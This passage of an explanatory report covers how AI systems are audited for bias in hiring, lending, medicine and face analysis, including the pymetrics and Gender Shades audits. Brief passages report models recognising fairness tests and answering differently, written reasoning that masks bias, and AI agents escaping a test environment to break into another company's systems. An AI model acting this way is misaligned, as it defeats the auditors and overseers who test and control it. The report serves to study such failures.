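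Only the 70 résumés with different decisions show which name the model favours. If names made no difference, these should divide about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from an even split:

(|50 − 20| − 1)² / (50 + 20) = 12.0

Any result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so this gap is unlikely to be chance. If the auditor had found these selection rates in two unrelated groups of 1,000 applicants, the three-point gap would not have been significant. Pairing the résumés makes the test more sensitive by removing the differences between applicants.

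The test measures how the model responds to a name, which may also suggest class, age or nationality. It can't show whether the model undervalues qualifications that are more common in one group, because both versions have the same qualifications.

### Why hiring studies disagree

Published results range from a preference for white men to a preference for Black women, partly because researchers have tested different models. In 2024, University of Washington researchers found that three models used to rank résumés favoured white-associated names 85% of the time and never favoured Black men's names over white men's. The 85% figure doesn't measure how much better the favoured names did.

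*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports the same test on 14 chatbot models, using 24,024 pairs of applications to real job postings. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, chose only the white-associated name in 953 pairs and only the Black-associated name in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by between 0.4 and 3.0 points, and most also favoured women.

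Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in post-training reversed the gap. *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found a slight preference for women and non-white candidates and proposed the same cause. The timing fits this explanation, but confirming it would require testing the same model before and after post-training. The trend Gao and colleagues report also depends on a single model from 2023.

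Averages by race can hide different results for men and women. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* tested leading models on about 361,000 invented résumés and found that the models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men.

Bias also depends on details in the prompt. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that instructions to avoid bias left little difference between groups in simple tests. When they added a real company's name, location and culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning gave neutral-sounding justifications, so reading it would not have exposed the bias.

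A model can also favour women in one task and men in another. Gao and colleagues asked only whether to invite the candidate. Keita and colleagues made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés and asked five models to estimate a salary, with each model playing two kinds of recruiter. In all ten combinations of model and recruiter, the average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions.

Part of the salary gap came from how the résumés described people. The male versions used words such as "decisive" and the female versions words such as "empathetic". When Keita and colleagues gave both versions the same description, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate, but only in some models. Where this effect was detectable, it explained about a third to three-fifths of the gap.

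Names may also give different results from other signals of identity. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compares names, dialect, past conversations and stated identity in 14.8 million requests for medical, legal and salary advice. Changing the type of signal altered the models' answers more than changing the race it suggested. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, Black users appeared to get favourable answers more often with some signals and less often with others.

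Some reported gaps between groups may come from the test itself. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five recent models on hiring, lending and medical triage, changing only the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for repeated tests. When the models ranked four candidates, being listed first helped about as much as, or more than, any group difference they measured. An auditor who always listed white candidates first could mistake this advantage for racial bias.

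The models also detected obvious tests. When candidates differed only in name, the models always ranked them equally, and their answers to a follow-up question usually described the request as a fairness test. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore relied on rankings of candidates who differed in quality. The hiring results rule out a penalty for Black names of more than about 0.05 of a place, but the lending and triage results were less precise and could have missed larger gaps.

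### Results in medicine and lending

Medical studies also reach different conclusions, partly because they cover different groups and decisions. Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different descriptions of the patient. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for other patients. They also recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes. In a later test, *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-5 was no better than GPT-4o.

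*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) looked only at race and sex in the treatment of pain. It tested 17 models in 24 configurations, and none of the 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction. For estimates of pain, the results ruled out differences of more than one point on a ten-point scale. The evidence on strong painkillers was weaker, because a gap of about 20 percentage points could have gone undetected in the first of the paper's two studies.

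Models can also change their answers when the prompt stays the same. In one study, a clinical AI agent did so in 8.7% of repeated cases. In another study, of emergency triage, changing the patient's gender altered between 9.9% and 43.8% of answers, depending on the model. A figure near the bottom of that range might be little more than noise. The auditor should measure how often answers change when the same prompt is repeated, then check whether the changes favour one group.

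In lending, *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) found large differences between models. The researchers took real American mortgage applications from areas with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents and made a second version of each. The second version kept the applicant's finances but used neighbourhood details from a mostly white area in the same region with similar incomes. The table converts some of the denial rates into approval rates.

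| Model and comparison | Approved, original area | Approved, mostly white area | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Hispanic areas of New York | 45.3% | 66.0% | 0.69 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B, Hispanic areas of New York | 49.6% | 62.7% | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Black areas of New York | 31.3% | 37.5% | 0.83 |
| Mistral-7B, Black areas of Illinois | 50.2% | 52.5% | 0.96 |

Mistral's decisions differed little between the two versions of an application, but when it refused both, it usually gave more reasons for the one from the minority area, so that applicant would have more problems to fix before reapplying. Telling the models to ignore the neighbourhood's demographics did not reliably narrow the gaps and sometimes widened them.

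These figures may not apply to real lenders. All four models are small, and the prompts stated the percentage of minority residents, which a lender could leave out. Human lenders had also refused every application in the sample, so the approval rates describe unusually weak applicants. Agarwal and colleagues changed only the inputs, so they can't tell whether pretraining or later training caused the gaps. The other hiring and medical tests have the same limitation.

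### What developers disclose

Outside researchers can audit C4 and LAION because anyone can obtain them. Deas and colleagues could not examine the data used to train GPT-4o or Llama 3 because OpenAI and Meta have not released it. The 12 collections they studied include some built to imitate commercial data, but nobody outside the companies can tell how closely they match it.

Leading developers have published more about their tests than about their data. In 2024, OpenAI reported on whether ChatGPT answered users differently depending on their names. Anthropic's 2025 system cards, the reports it issues with new models, included scores on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. Neither test measures how a model would sort an employer's applicants.

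The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. In the European Commission's template, issued in July 2025, developers list the approximate amount of each type of data, the main public datasets, and the web domains that supplied the most content. They also describe any use of customers' data or data generated by other models, and the steps they took to respect copyright and remove illegal material.

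The summary can show that a model learned mainly from English-language news sites, or that it used a dataset with known faults. The developer doesn't have to report how many documents each filter removed, or whether the filters removed more text by or about some groups than others. A developer that had built C4 could name its largest source, Google's patent site, and complete the rest of the template without revealing how the blocklist affected text in African American English. An auditor needs both the discarded and the kept documents to measure that effect.

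### Testing the particular use

Even a thorough audit of a general model covers only the tasks, prompts and settings the auditor tried. Young and Matthews gave their models the same pain cases, with a white man as the patient. The share of responses recommending the high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93%, depending on the model and how they ran it. A hospital that changes its model or how it runs it can't assume an earlier test still applies.

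Further training for a specific task can also change which group a model serves best. *From Global to Local* (2025) compared CLIP's performance by gender and skin tone before and after developers adapted it to answer questions about images or write captions. The adapted models did not reliably favor the same group as the original.

An employer should therefore test the system it plans to use, with its own job descriptions, instructions and selection threshold. It can change the names on real applications to look for direct effects, then compare selection rates and errors among actual applicants to find problems that a name swap would miss. The test also needs to include the recruiters. In a University of Washington study, 528 people showed little racial bias when they chose candidates without AI recommendations, but followed the bias in the recommendations when they had them.

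## What do outside auditors find that companies miss?

A company usually knows its own system better than outsiders do, but it decides what to test and whether to disclose the results. Outsiders are more likely to ask questions the company had no reason to ask. For example, industry reviewers had judged the health algorithm by how well it predicted costs, and it took outside researchers to check whether patients with the same score were equally ill. Outsiders may also compare groups that nobody in the company thought to compare.

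An auditor's freedom to publish the results matters as much as the test itself. The Home Office commissioned tests of face searches on the Police National Database, and the public learned the results more than a year after police chiefs did.

Outside auditors miss things too. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that a company's own staff have the deepest technical access, while outside researchers and users see how a system behaves in real use, which controlled tests can miss.

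### What each kind of access can reveal

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a system and study its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gives to each possible answer. White-box access covers the whole model, including the numbers it computes while handling an input, and lets the auditor retrain it. "Outside-the-box" access covers the training data, source code, documents, details of how people use the system, and the company's own test results.

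The table applies these distinctions to bias. It separates public outputs from a query interface, and records of real decisions from training data, because each reveals different faults.

| Access | Faults an auditor can find | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public outputs, such as search results | Obvious differences in how a system shows or treats groups | Results that nobody has published |
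| A query interface | Unequal error rates on the auditor's own test set; answers that change with a name | The cause, and the results for real applicants |
| Records of decisions and outcomes | Unequal selection or error rates among real people; a badly chosen target | Outcomes for people the system turned away |
| Training data and documents | Missing groups, biased labels, proxies | Whether the finished model learned the fault |
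| Model internals | Signs that the model has inferred race or sex; answers the company has tampered with | Where the fault came from |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an auditor needs at least a query interface, because it provides concrete evidence about the system under audit, which documents alone can't. But Casper and colleagues describe several ways queries can mislead. Auditors learn only about the inputs they think to try. If a product combines a model with a filter that blocks some of its answers, auditors can't test the two separately. A company that knows the test questions can also correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault.

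Access to a model's internals can give auditors stronger evidence that a fault is absent than testing its answers can. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter conservative and liberal users by agreeing with each. An auditor could test hundreds of conversations and still miss the flattery. With access to the internals, the auditor could train a classifier to guess a user's politics from the numbers the model computes during a conversation. If the classifier can't guess correctly, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics. An auditor could look for an applicant's race or sex in the same way, but finding it would not prove that the model uses it.

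Auditors can best identify the causes of bias by examining training data and documents. For instance, an auditor who learns that an unrepresentative group of people produced the training examples knows which biases to look for in the model.

Other resources can help an auditor more than greater access to a model. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small models with known gaps between their average predictions for two groups. They then trained another model, the "probe", to estimate each gap from 4 to 100 queries, varying the probe's size and its access to the audited model's internals. The number of queries and the size of the probe affected the accuracy of the estimates more than access to the internals did.

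The number of queries matters so much partly because of sampling error. Suppose a lender's model approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B. An auditor who submits 50 invented applications from each group will typically misjudge the 20-point gap by about 10 points. With 1,000 from each group, the typical error is about two points.

But access to a model's internals was decisive when the company might be cheating. Using another 1,500 models, Goyal and colleagues tested whether an auditor could tell if a developer had reported the model's real response to a query or its response to a different input. For example, a lender could answer a query about a group B applicant with the decision for a similar applicant from group A. Each answer would look plausible, and the audit would not show the disparity.

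Goyal and colleagues used small models with five input variables, and the "data" they varied was the number of queries. So their experiment can't show how much an auditor gains from seeing the training data.

### Gender Shades

The best-known outside audit of a commercial AI product, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), used only black-box access. It tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii (a Chinese company that sells its software as Face++) that guess whether a face is male or female. In their documentation, none of the companies described their training data or reported accuracy on existing benchmarks for the task.

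Buolamwini and Gebru found that 79.6% of the people in one benchmark and 86.2% in another had lighter skin. They built a better-balanced test set from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. All six countries had a high proportion of women in parliament, and the photographs were free to use. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type, using a six-point medical scale. The researchers called the first three types "lighter" and the other three "darker". Lighter-skinned men were the largest group, at 30.3% of the set, and darker-skinned women made up 21.3%.

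They ran the tests in April and May 2017. The table shows the percentage of people each program misclassified.

| | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Testing by sex alone or skin type alone would have shown a problem but understated it. Microsoft's error rate was 10.7% for all women and 12.9% for all darker-skinned people, about half its rate for darker-skinned women.

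The mix of people in the test set also had a large effect on the overall error rates. In IJB-A, one of the older benchmarks, 4.4% of the people were darker-skinned women and 59.4% were lighter-skinned men. With that mix in the new test set and the same error rates within each group, Microsoft's overall error rate would have been about 2% instead of 6%, and IBM's about 5% instead of 12%.

Poor photographs could also have explained the gap, because the European pictures tended to be sharper and more uniform than the African ones. But the South African photographs were sharp and consistent, and many of the 437 politicians in them had lighter skin, so Buolamwini and Gebru analyzed that group separately. Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in the group and nobody else, so differences between the countries' photographs can't fully explain the gap.

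The audit could not establish what caused the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that skin colour may be correlated with face shapes, or with ways of presenting oneself as a man or woman, that were scarce in the training data. They would have needed the companies' training data to check this. The audit was also limited to two genders because the products recognised only two.

### What changed after the audit

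All three companies released new versions within seven months of the audit. Raji and Buolamwini (2019) report in *Actionable Auditing* that when these were tested on the same photographs in August 2018, the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, to 17% or lower for every company. Overall error rates had fallen by 5.7 to 8.3 points.

Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had left out. Amazon's program misclassified 8.7% of all the people tested and 31.4% of the darker-skinned women. The figures for Kairos, a smaller company, were 6.6% and 22.5%.

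This is fairly good evidence that publication prompted the improvement. The named companies all updated their products soon afterwards, and the products improved most for the group the audit had singled out. Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women was still close to IBM's from the year before, so the gains don't seem to come from an advance that reached every supplier.

But the comparison involves only five companies, and the ones named weren't chosen at random. The first audit didn't test Amazon or Kairos, so we can't tell whether they had been improving too. Microsoft, IBM and Megvii may have had updates planned already. Error rates for darker-skinned women also had the most room to fall, since Microsoft had no mistakes left to correct on lighter-skinned men. The companies could also have tuned their programs to the test set, which was available to download, or to similar portraits.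 A new set of ordinary snapshots would have been a harder test.

The audit probably led the named companies to act sooner, but it can't show how much of their improvement would have happened anyway. It also did little for customers of Amazon and Kairos. In *Actionable Auditing Revisited* (2023), Raji and Buolamwini wrote that researchers still struggled to understand the real-world impact of such audits.

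The 2018 error rates no longer apply to what these companies sell. IBM told the US Congress in June 2020 that it had stopped offering general-purpose face-analysis software, and Microsoft announced in June 2022 that it would withdraw the feature that guesses gender. Face-matching software is a separate product, and the police tests show that it can still make far more mistakes on some groups than on others.

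### The British audits of recruitment software

The ICO, Britain's data-protection regulator, had much better access when it audited suppliers of AI recruitment tools, with their agreement, between August 2023 and May 2024. The tools searched for candidates, scored CVs and assessed people through games or interviews. According to the ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024), the auditors read policies and design documents, interviewed staff and examined evidence such as system specifications. This evidence shows how the suppliers tested their tools, but not how unequal the tools' results were.

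Many suppliers monitored accuracy and bias and had acted on what they found, for instance by giving less weight to a variable that disadvantaged one group. But several guessed candidates' gender and ethnicity instead of asking. They often guessed from names, and often without the candidates' knowledge. The guesses worked only for broad categories such as "white", "black" and "Asian", and couldn't cover characteristics such as disability. The suppliers generally couldn't show that the guesses were accurate enough for a bias test, and very few had considered the risk that such a test would miss real bias.

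The ICO suggests an optional survey of candidates after the recruitment process. That would be more accurate than guessing from names, but it could hide a disparity if rejected applicants are less willing to answer.

One supplier had launched its tool without a planned accuracy test, relying on the tool being "at least better than random". The ICO said this standard would usually not be enough for a tool that makes decisions without human involvement. This tool gave recruiters only indicative grades in a few areas, and they could change grades they thought were wrong. It also learned from those changes, so it could have picked up the recruiters' prejudices as well as their corrections.

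Another supplier kept a large database of possible candidates and guessed their gender and ethnicity. It used the guesses to let recruiters filter groups in or out of search results, not to check for bias. It had also split its data at random into training and test sets without checking that they were representative, and couldn't clearly explain how it kept them apart.

The ICO made 296 recommendations. The suppliers accepted 97% of them in full and the rest in part. The ICO later confirmed that the suppliers with the most serious outstanding problems had started work on the changes, but the report includes no error rates or selection rates from before and after.

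The ICO's report doesn't name the suppliers, so an employer can't use it to avoid the tool that was "better than random", and a rejected applicant can't find out whether that tool scored them. Suppliers with the most to hide could also have declined to take part. But the ICO could see how suppliers worked, whereas Gender Shades named the products and measured the disparity but couldn't explain the cause.

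In March 2026 the ICO published *Recruitment rewired*, a follow-up on employers. More than 30 employers had volunteered to talk to the regulator. Many were probably letting software make decisions without meaningful human involvement, which requires more safeguards than they seemed to have. The ICO told employers to do more to monitor bias, but described the exercise as voluntary engagement, "not an audit or investigation". It then opened a consultation on new guidance, according to SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* (2026). The EU's data-protection authorities have chosen automated recruitment for their 2027 joint enforcement action, according to Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*.

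Campaigners have tested recruitment software without the suppliers' help. In early 2026 Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* investigation set up identical job listings on two platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, and applied with identical CVs. Each platform gave the same CV different scores. On Talenteria the differences were large enough to decide between an interview and a rejection. CVs written by ChatGPT scored higher than those written by people, even though they left out the names of employers and universities.

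The investigation found that the platforms were unreliable, but it did not compare groups, so it could not show discrimination. Anyone testing these platforms for racial bias will need to submit each CV many times to account for this variation.

### What stops outsiders from testing

Testing a hiring website with invented applicants often breaks its terms of use. American researchers who wanted to run such tests sued because they feared that breaking the terms could count as a computer crime. In 2020 a federal judge ruled in *Sandvig v. Barr* that it did not. A company can still close the researchers' accounts or sue them for breach of contract, and a small research group may be unable to afford a defence even if it would win.

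Auditors who work with a company avoid that risk but have to accept its conditions. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation into how OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Three researchers carried it out over six days at OpenAI's offices. They were limited to seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI remove any non-public information from their report. That investigation concerned security, but similar terms in a bias audit could rule out questions about particular groups or keep the results for those groups private.

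Companies have legitimate reasons for some limits on auditors' access, since training data may contain personal information and rivals could copy a model from its internals. But they also have an interest in avoiding scrutiny. Casper and colleagues cite Google's argument to the EU in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than reading its source code, a claim they call unsubstantiated.

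Cost limits what outsiders can test, even when nobody objects. Buolamwini and Gebru could use photographs that parliaments had already published, but most audits need new data. In the hypothetical diabetes audit, examining the feet of 400 people at £100 each would cost £40,000 before anyone tested a model.

A company can solve the cost problem by paying the auditor, but the auditor then has a reason to keep the client happy, and the company can choose the auditor who asks the easiest questions. The recruitment supplier that let employers filter candidates by guessed ethnicity had done no bias tests of its own and relied on an outside organisation that tested only artificial data. An employer might have found "externally tested for bias" reassuring without knowing that the test included no real candidates.

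### Proposals for protected access

Casper and colleagues propose several ways for auditors to examine a system without being able to copy it. In one, auditors test the model's internals through a research interface while the model stays on the company's servers. In another, auditors write tests using mock versions of the model and data, and the company then runs those tests on the real ones. For a bias audit, the mock data might contain invented applicant records with the same columns as the real ones, so the auditor could write a program that compares labels by group without seeing anyone's personal details. The auditor would need some way to confirm that the company had run the program on the right data.

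Auditors who need fuller access could work in a secure room at the company. The International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects nuclear facilities on site. Casper and colleagues also point to financial auditing, where confidentiality agreements protect the client and American law restricts auditors' conflicts of interest. Similar rules would reduce, but not remove, the pressure on an auditor paid by the company.

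Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors and companies could bargain over different resources. If a lender won't reveal its model's internals, an auditor who wants to measure a gap in approval rates could accept many more queries instead. An auditor who suspects the lender is doctoring its answers should not accept that trade.

In 2024, a group led by Shayne Longpre proposed a "safe harbour" for researchers who work without a company's permission. AI developers would promise not to sue researchers who followed agreed rules or suspend their accounts.

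Most outside auditing was still voluntary in 2026. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that developers decided what access outsiders had to leading AI systems, and often only let them query the systems. Access to training data and internal test results was "highly limited".

European law goes further in two areas. Article 74 of the AI Act gives regulators access to the training and test data of high-risk systems, including some used in hiring and credit. However, the main duties for those uses don't begin until December 2027, and the article doesn't give journalists or academics the same access. Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, approved researchers have been able to request internal data from the largest online platforms and search engines since October 2025 to study risks to the public. They could use it to find out whether a social network shows job adverts to men more often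 than to women, but not to examine the software an employer uses to reject applicants.

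## How can a system pass an audit and still discriminate?

An honest audit can pass a discriminatory system if it combines results that should be examined separately, or leaves out the groups, applicants or versions of the system where the discrimination occurs. The best-documented example is pymetrics, which sold game-based hiring tests. The company tried to remove bias from its models and paid university researchers to check its method. It then gave its records to another team, which found that about one job in ten failed the four-fifths rule for Black applicants.

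### How pymetrics built its models

Applicants played 12 or 16 short online games designed to measure traits such as processing speed, trust and willingness to take risks. For each role, at least 50 of the employer's current staff played the same games. pymetrics trained a model to distinguish these employees from people in its database, then recommended applicants who played like the employees. The employees were supposed to be high performers, but the employer had already chosen to hire them, so a model could repeat old hiring preferences.

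pymetrics (2023) told customers that it would "proactively debias each of our algorithms". Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, explain how. The company kept a separate "bias group", usually of more than 10,000 past players who had reported their race and sex, with equal shares from each group. It searched for the combination of game results that predicted well with the least disparity, and compared pass rates in the bias group at two thresholds. If the lowest group's pass rate was less than 80% of the highest group's, company policy was not to release the model.

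### The audit that pymetrics passed

Wilson and colleagues examined this process in summer 2020. They read the source code and the files from seven completed models, and had the full data for one of them. They also tried to get a biased model past the checks by feeding the software manipulated employee data. Each time, the software either corrected the bias or failed to produce a model the company could release.

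Some groups had more missing game results than others, and pymetrics filled these gaps with the median value. This could have distorted the comparison between groups, but when the auditors filled the gaps in other ways, the impact ratios hardly changed.

pymetrics funded the audit through a grant to Northeastern University and paid before it saw the findings. The auditors could publish unfavourable results after giving the company 30 days to fix any problems. Four pymetrics employees were co-authors of the paper, but the auditors say the company did not alter their methods or results. In their own report, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, concluded that pymetrics "passed this audit", subject to stated limitations.

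The pymetrics auditors had agreed not to question the four-fifths rule or the company's choice of groups. They also did not examine the yearly checks that the company said it ran on models already in use. They established that the company followed its testing process, but not how its models had treated real applicants.

### How pooling jobs hides a disparity

pymetrics's own researchers did study real applicants, and found no differences that would prompt scrutiny under American discrimination law. But according to Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, they reported only aggregate results across jobs and employers.

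Suppose two jobs each attract 500 applicants from group A and 500 from group B.

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 250 (50%) | 350 (70%) | 0.71 |
| Job 2 | 350 (70%) | 250 (50%) | 0.71 |
| Both jobs | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 1.00 |

Both jobs fail the four-fifths rule, but when they are pooled, the groups' selection rates are equal. Averaging the ratios also hides the failure. Group A's ratio is 0.71 in the first job and 1 in the second, where it is the most selected group, so its average is 0.86, above the rule's 0.8 threshold.

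Pooling applicants across jobs can also create a disparity that doesn't exist in any single job. Suppose job 1 accepts 80% of applicants from each group and job 2 accepts 20%. In group B, 400 people apply for job 1 and 100 for job 2. In group A, 100 apply for job 1 and 400 for job 2. The pooled selection rates are 68% for group B and 32% for group A, which gives an impact ratio of 0.47.

The remedy is to calculate impact ratios for each position and publish how many positions fail. Bommasani and colleagues recommend this to regulators and auditors. They also note that official guidance for New York City's audit law appears to combine data from different positions and employers.

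### What the results for each position showed

Bommasani and colleagues analysed 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people submitted for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. pymetrics supplied the data but could not veto the findings.

The table shows the results by race. "Adverse impact" here means that a group's impact ratio is below 0.8 and the gap is statistically significant.

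| | Pooled selection rate | Pooled impact ratio | Tested positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications going to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 82 of 772 (10.62%) | 25.87% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 47 of 883 (5.32%) | 14.74% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 6 of 748 (0.80%) | 1.56% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 4 of 877 (0.46%) | 0.82% |

No group showed adverse impact when the results were pooled across positions, but some individual positions did show it. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants for those positions at the same rate as the group recommended most often, 11,513 more applications from Black applicants and 29,320 more from Asian applicants would have succeeded at this stage.

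To test whether a gap was significant, the researchers compared each group's selection rate, *s*₁, with the rate of the most selected group, *s*₂. With *n*₁ and *n*₂ applicants in the two groups, the combined selection rate is

*p* = (*s*₁*n*₁ + *s*₂*n*₂) / (*n*₁ + *n*₂)

and the test statistic is

*z* = (*s*₂ − *s*₁) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

A *z* of at least 1.96 is significant at the 5% level. In each of the invented jobs, *p* is 0.6 and *z* is 0.2/0.031, or about 6.5. With only 20 applicants from each group, the same selection rates would give a *z* of 1.3, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

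Before correction for repeated testing, 136 of the 772 positions (17.6%) showed adverse impact against Black applicants. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction reduced the number to 82. Bommasani and colleagues note that the uncorrected results may matter just as much for enforcement, because a regulator can choose to investigate particular employers.

In *Q&A* (Smith, 2026), an interview with the researchers, Sarah Bana compares the pattern to a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs. An average can also hide large gaps when the model doesn't favour the group for any job. If a quarter of a group's applications go to jobs with an impact ratio of 0.6 and the rest go to jobs with equal selection rates, the pooled ratio can be 0.9, the same as the pooled ratio for Black applicants here.

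Sorting the positions by occupation didn't reveal much more. Only architecture and engineering had average impact ratios below 0.8, at 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants.

### What the position results can't establish

About 60% of applicants had no recorded race, partly because employers decided whether pymetrics could ask. The researchers also excluded positions with fewer than 30 applicants who had reported their race. They expect their totals to understate how many people and positions were affected. But uneven response rates could make the ratio for any one position too high or too low.

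Zhang and Chu (2026) warn in *Same Model, Different People* that picking the groups with the highest and lowest rates, then testing them on the same records, exaggerates significance. Bommasani and colleagues chose only the highest group this way, so their significance test should exaggerate less, but the correction for repeated tests doesn't remove the problem.

The study also doesn't show what caused the disparities. Bana guesses that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. One game uses popping balloons to measure appetite for risk, and she points out that risk may look different to someone living in poverty. The employees used as training examples may also have come from workforces with little diversity. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to retrain the models with different games or employees.

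The results don't show that any employer broke the law either. The researchers couldn't tell whether an equally useful model with less disparity was available, and some applicants applied for jobs outside the United States. The researchers also didn't know how employers used the recommendations, but they treated "not recommended" as close to rejection because the average position received 2,404 applications, too many for people to read. Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*).

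### When one supplier rejects the same person repeatedly

Testing each position separately still misses people whom the same supplier's models reject repeatedly. The supplier pymetrics stored applicants' game results and reused them for 330 days, and 42 of its models served more than one company. An applicant to two employers could therefore get the same score from both.

Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them. Of those who applied for ten, 4% were recommended for none. If every application had an independent 41.8% chance of failure, the average in the data, these figures would be about 3% and 0.02%. Bommasani and colleagues allowed for some positions being harder to get than others, and still found that repeated rejection was more common than chance would predict. In the 83,000-application experiment on applicants' names, which covered 108 large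 American companies, repeated rejection was about as common as chance would predict.

The researchers then had pymetrics run 495 models on a random sample of applicants, and obtained results for 939 people. At least 52 models recommended each of them. But applicants would need to apply for about 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions were independent.

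A supplier's models may reject the same applicants at every client. This harm need not follow race or sex, so comparing groups may not reveal it. An auditor would have to follow the same applicants across all of the supplier's clients and report how many the models reject every time. A single employer can't do this because it sees only its own applicants.

### Groups that the audit leaves out

Wilson and colleagues checked that pymetrics tested seven categories: men, women and five racial or ethnic groups. They agreed not to test combinations such as Black women. The company had been interested in testing them, but feared legal trouble if it chose a less accurate model to meet a standard that regulators didn't require. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) explain in *Auditing the Audits* that New York City's required audits also cover sex and race. An audit limited to those categories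 could pass a system that rejects most older or disabled applicants.

Bommasani and colleagues did test combinations of race and sex.

| | Tested positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications going to those positions |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 17 (1.75%) | 0.56% |
| Black applicants | 82 (10.62%) | 25.87% |
| Black men | 71 (9.67%) | 35.43% |
| Black women | 56 (8.48%) | 43.84% |

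An audit by sex alone would have found almost no adverse impact against women, even though more than 40% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against them. Part of this difference may come from the method, because splitting applicants into more groups tends to raise the highest selection rate, which lowers every other group's impact ratio.

Before testing begins, the auditor should list the characteristics, and combinations of them, on which the system could plausibly discriminate. The published results should label any that were left out "not tested" and give the reason, so that readers would not mistake a pass on race and sex for a pass on disability.

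### Equal selection rates without evidence of validity

A hiring test is valid if it measures what the job requires. Wilson and colleagues did not check whether pymetrics' games measured this, because they considered it beyond their expertise as computer scientists. pymetrics confidentially showed them its own validation studies, and the researchers encouraged the company to publish the results. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of validity either.

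Equal selection rates can hide unequal treatment. A bank could approve the same share of applicants from two groups while choosing carefully in one and drawing lots in the other. Adjusting a model until its selection rates match could even cause this problem, if the adjustment removes information that predicts performance well in only one group.

An audit should therefore compare scores with later job performance, separately for each group, after checking the performance ratings themselves for bias.

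The employer will have no performance records for people it turned away. Bana suggests letting a random selection of applicants through the first stage, whatever their score, to see how they do. For a position with 2,404 applications and a typical rejection rate, letting through one in 20 of the rejected applicants would add about 50 people. That might be enough to reveal a test that doesn't work at all, but it is too few to compare groups reliably. For that, a supplier would need to combine results from similar jobs.

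### A test sample unlike the real applicants

Differences in who was tested may explain how pymetrics could pass one study and do badly in another. Before release, the company tested each model on a "bias group" of past players from many jobs, whereas Bommasani and colleagues looked at the people who applied for each position. Having equal numbers from each racial group makes a comparison more precise, but the people in it aren't necessarily typical of those who will apply.

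Suppose a model recommends 70% of graduates and 40% of non-graduates, whatever their group. In the test sample, half of each group are graduates.

| | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates in the test sample | 50% | 50% | |
| Selection rate in the test | 55% | 55% | 1.00 |
| Graduates among real applicants | 20% | 80% | |
| Selection rate in use | 46% | 64% | 0.72 |

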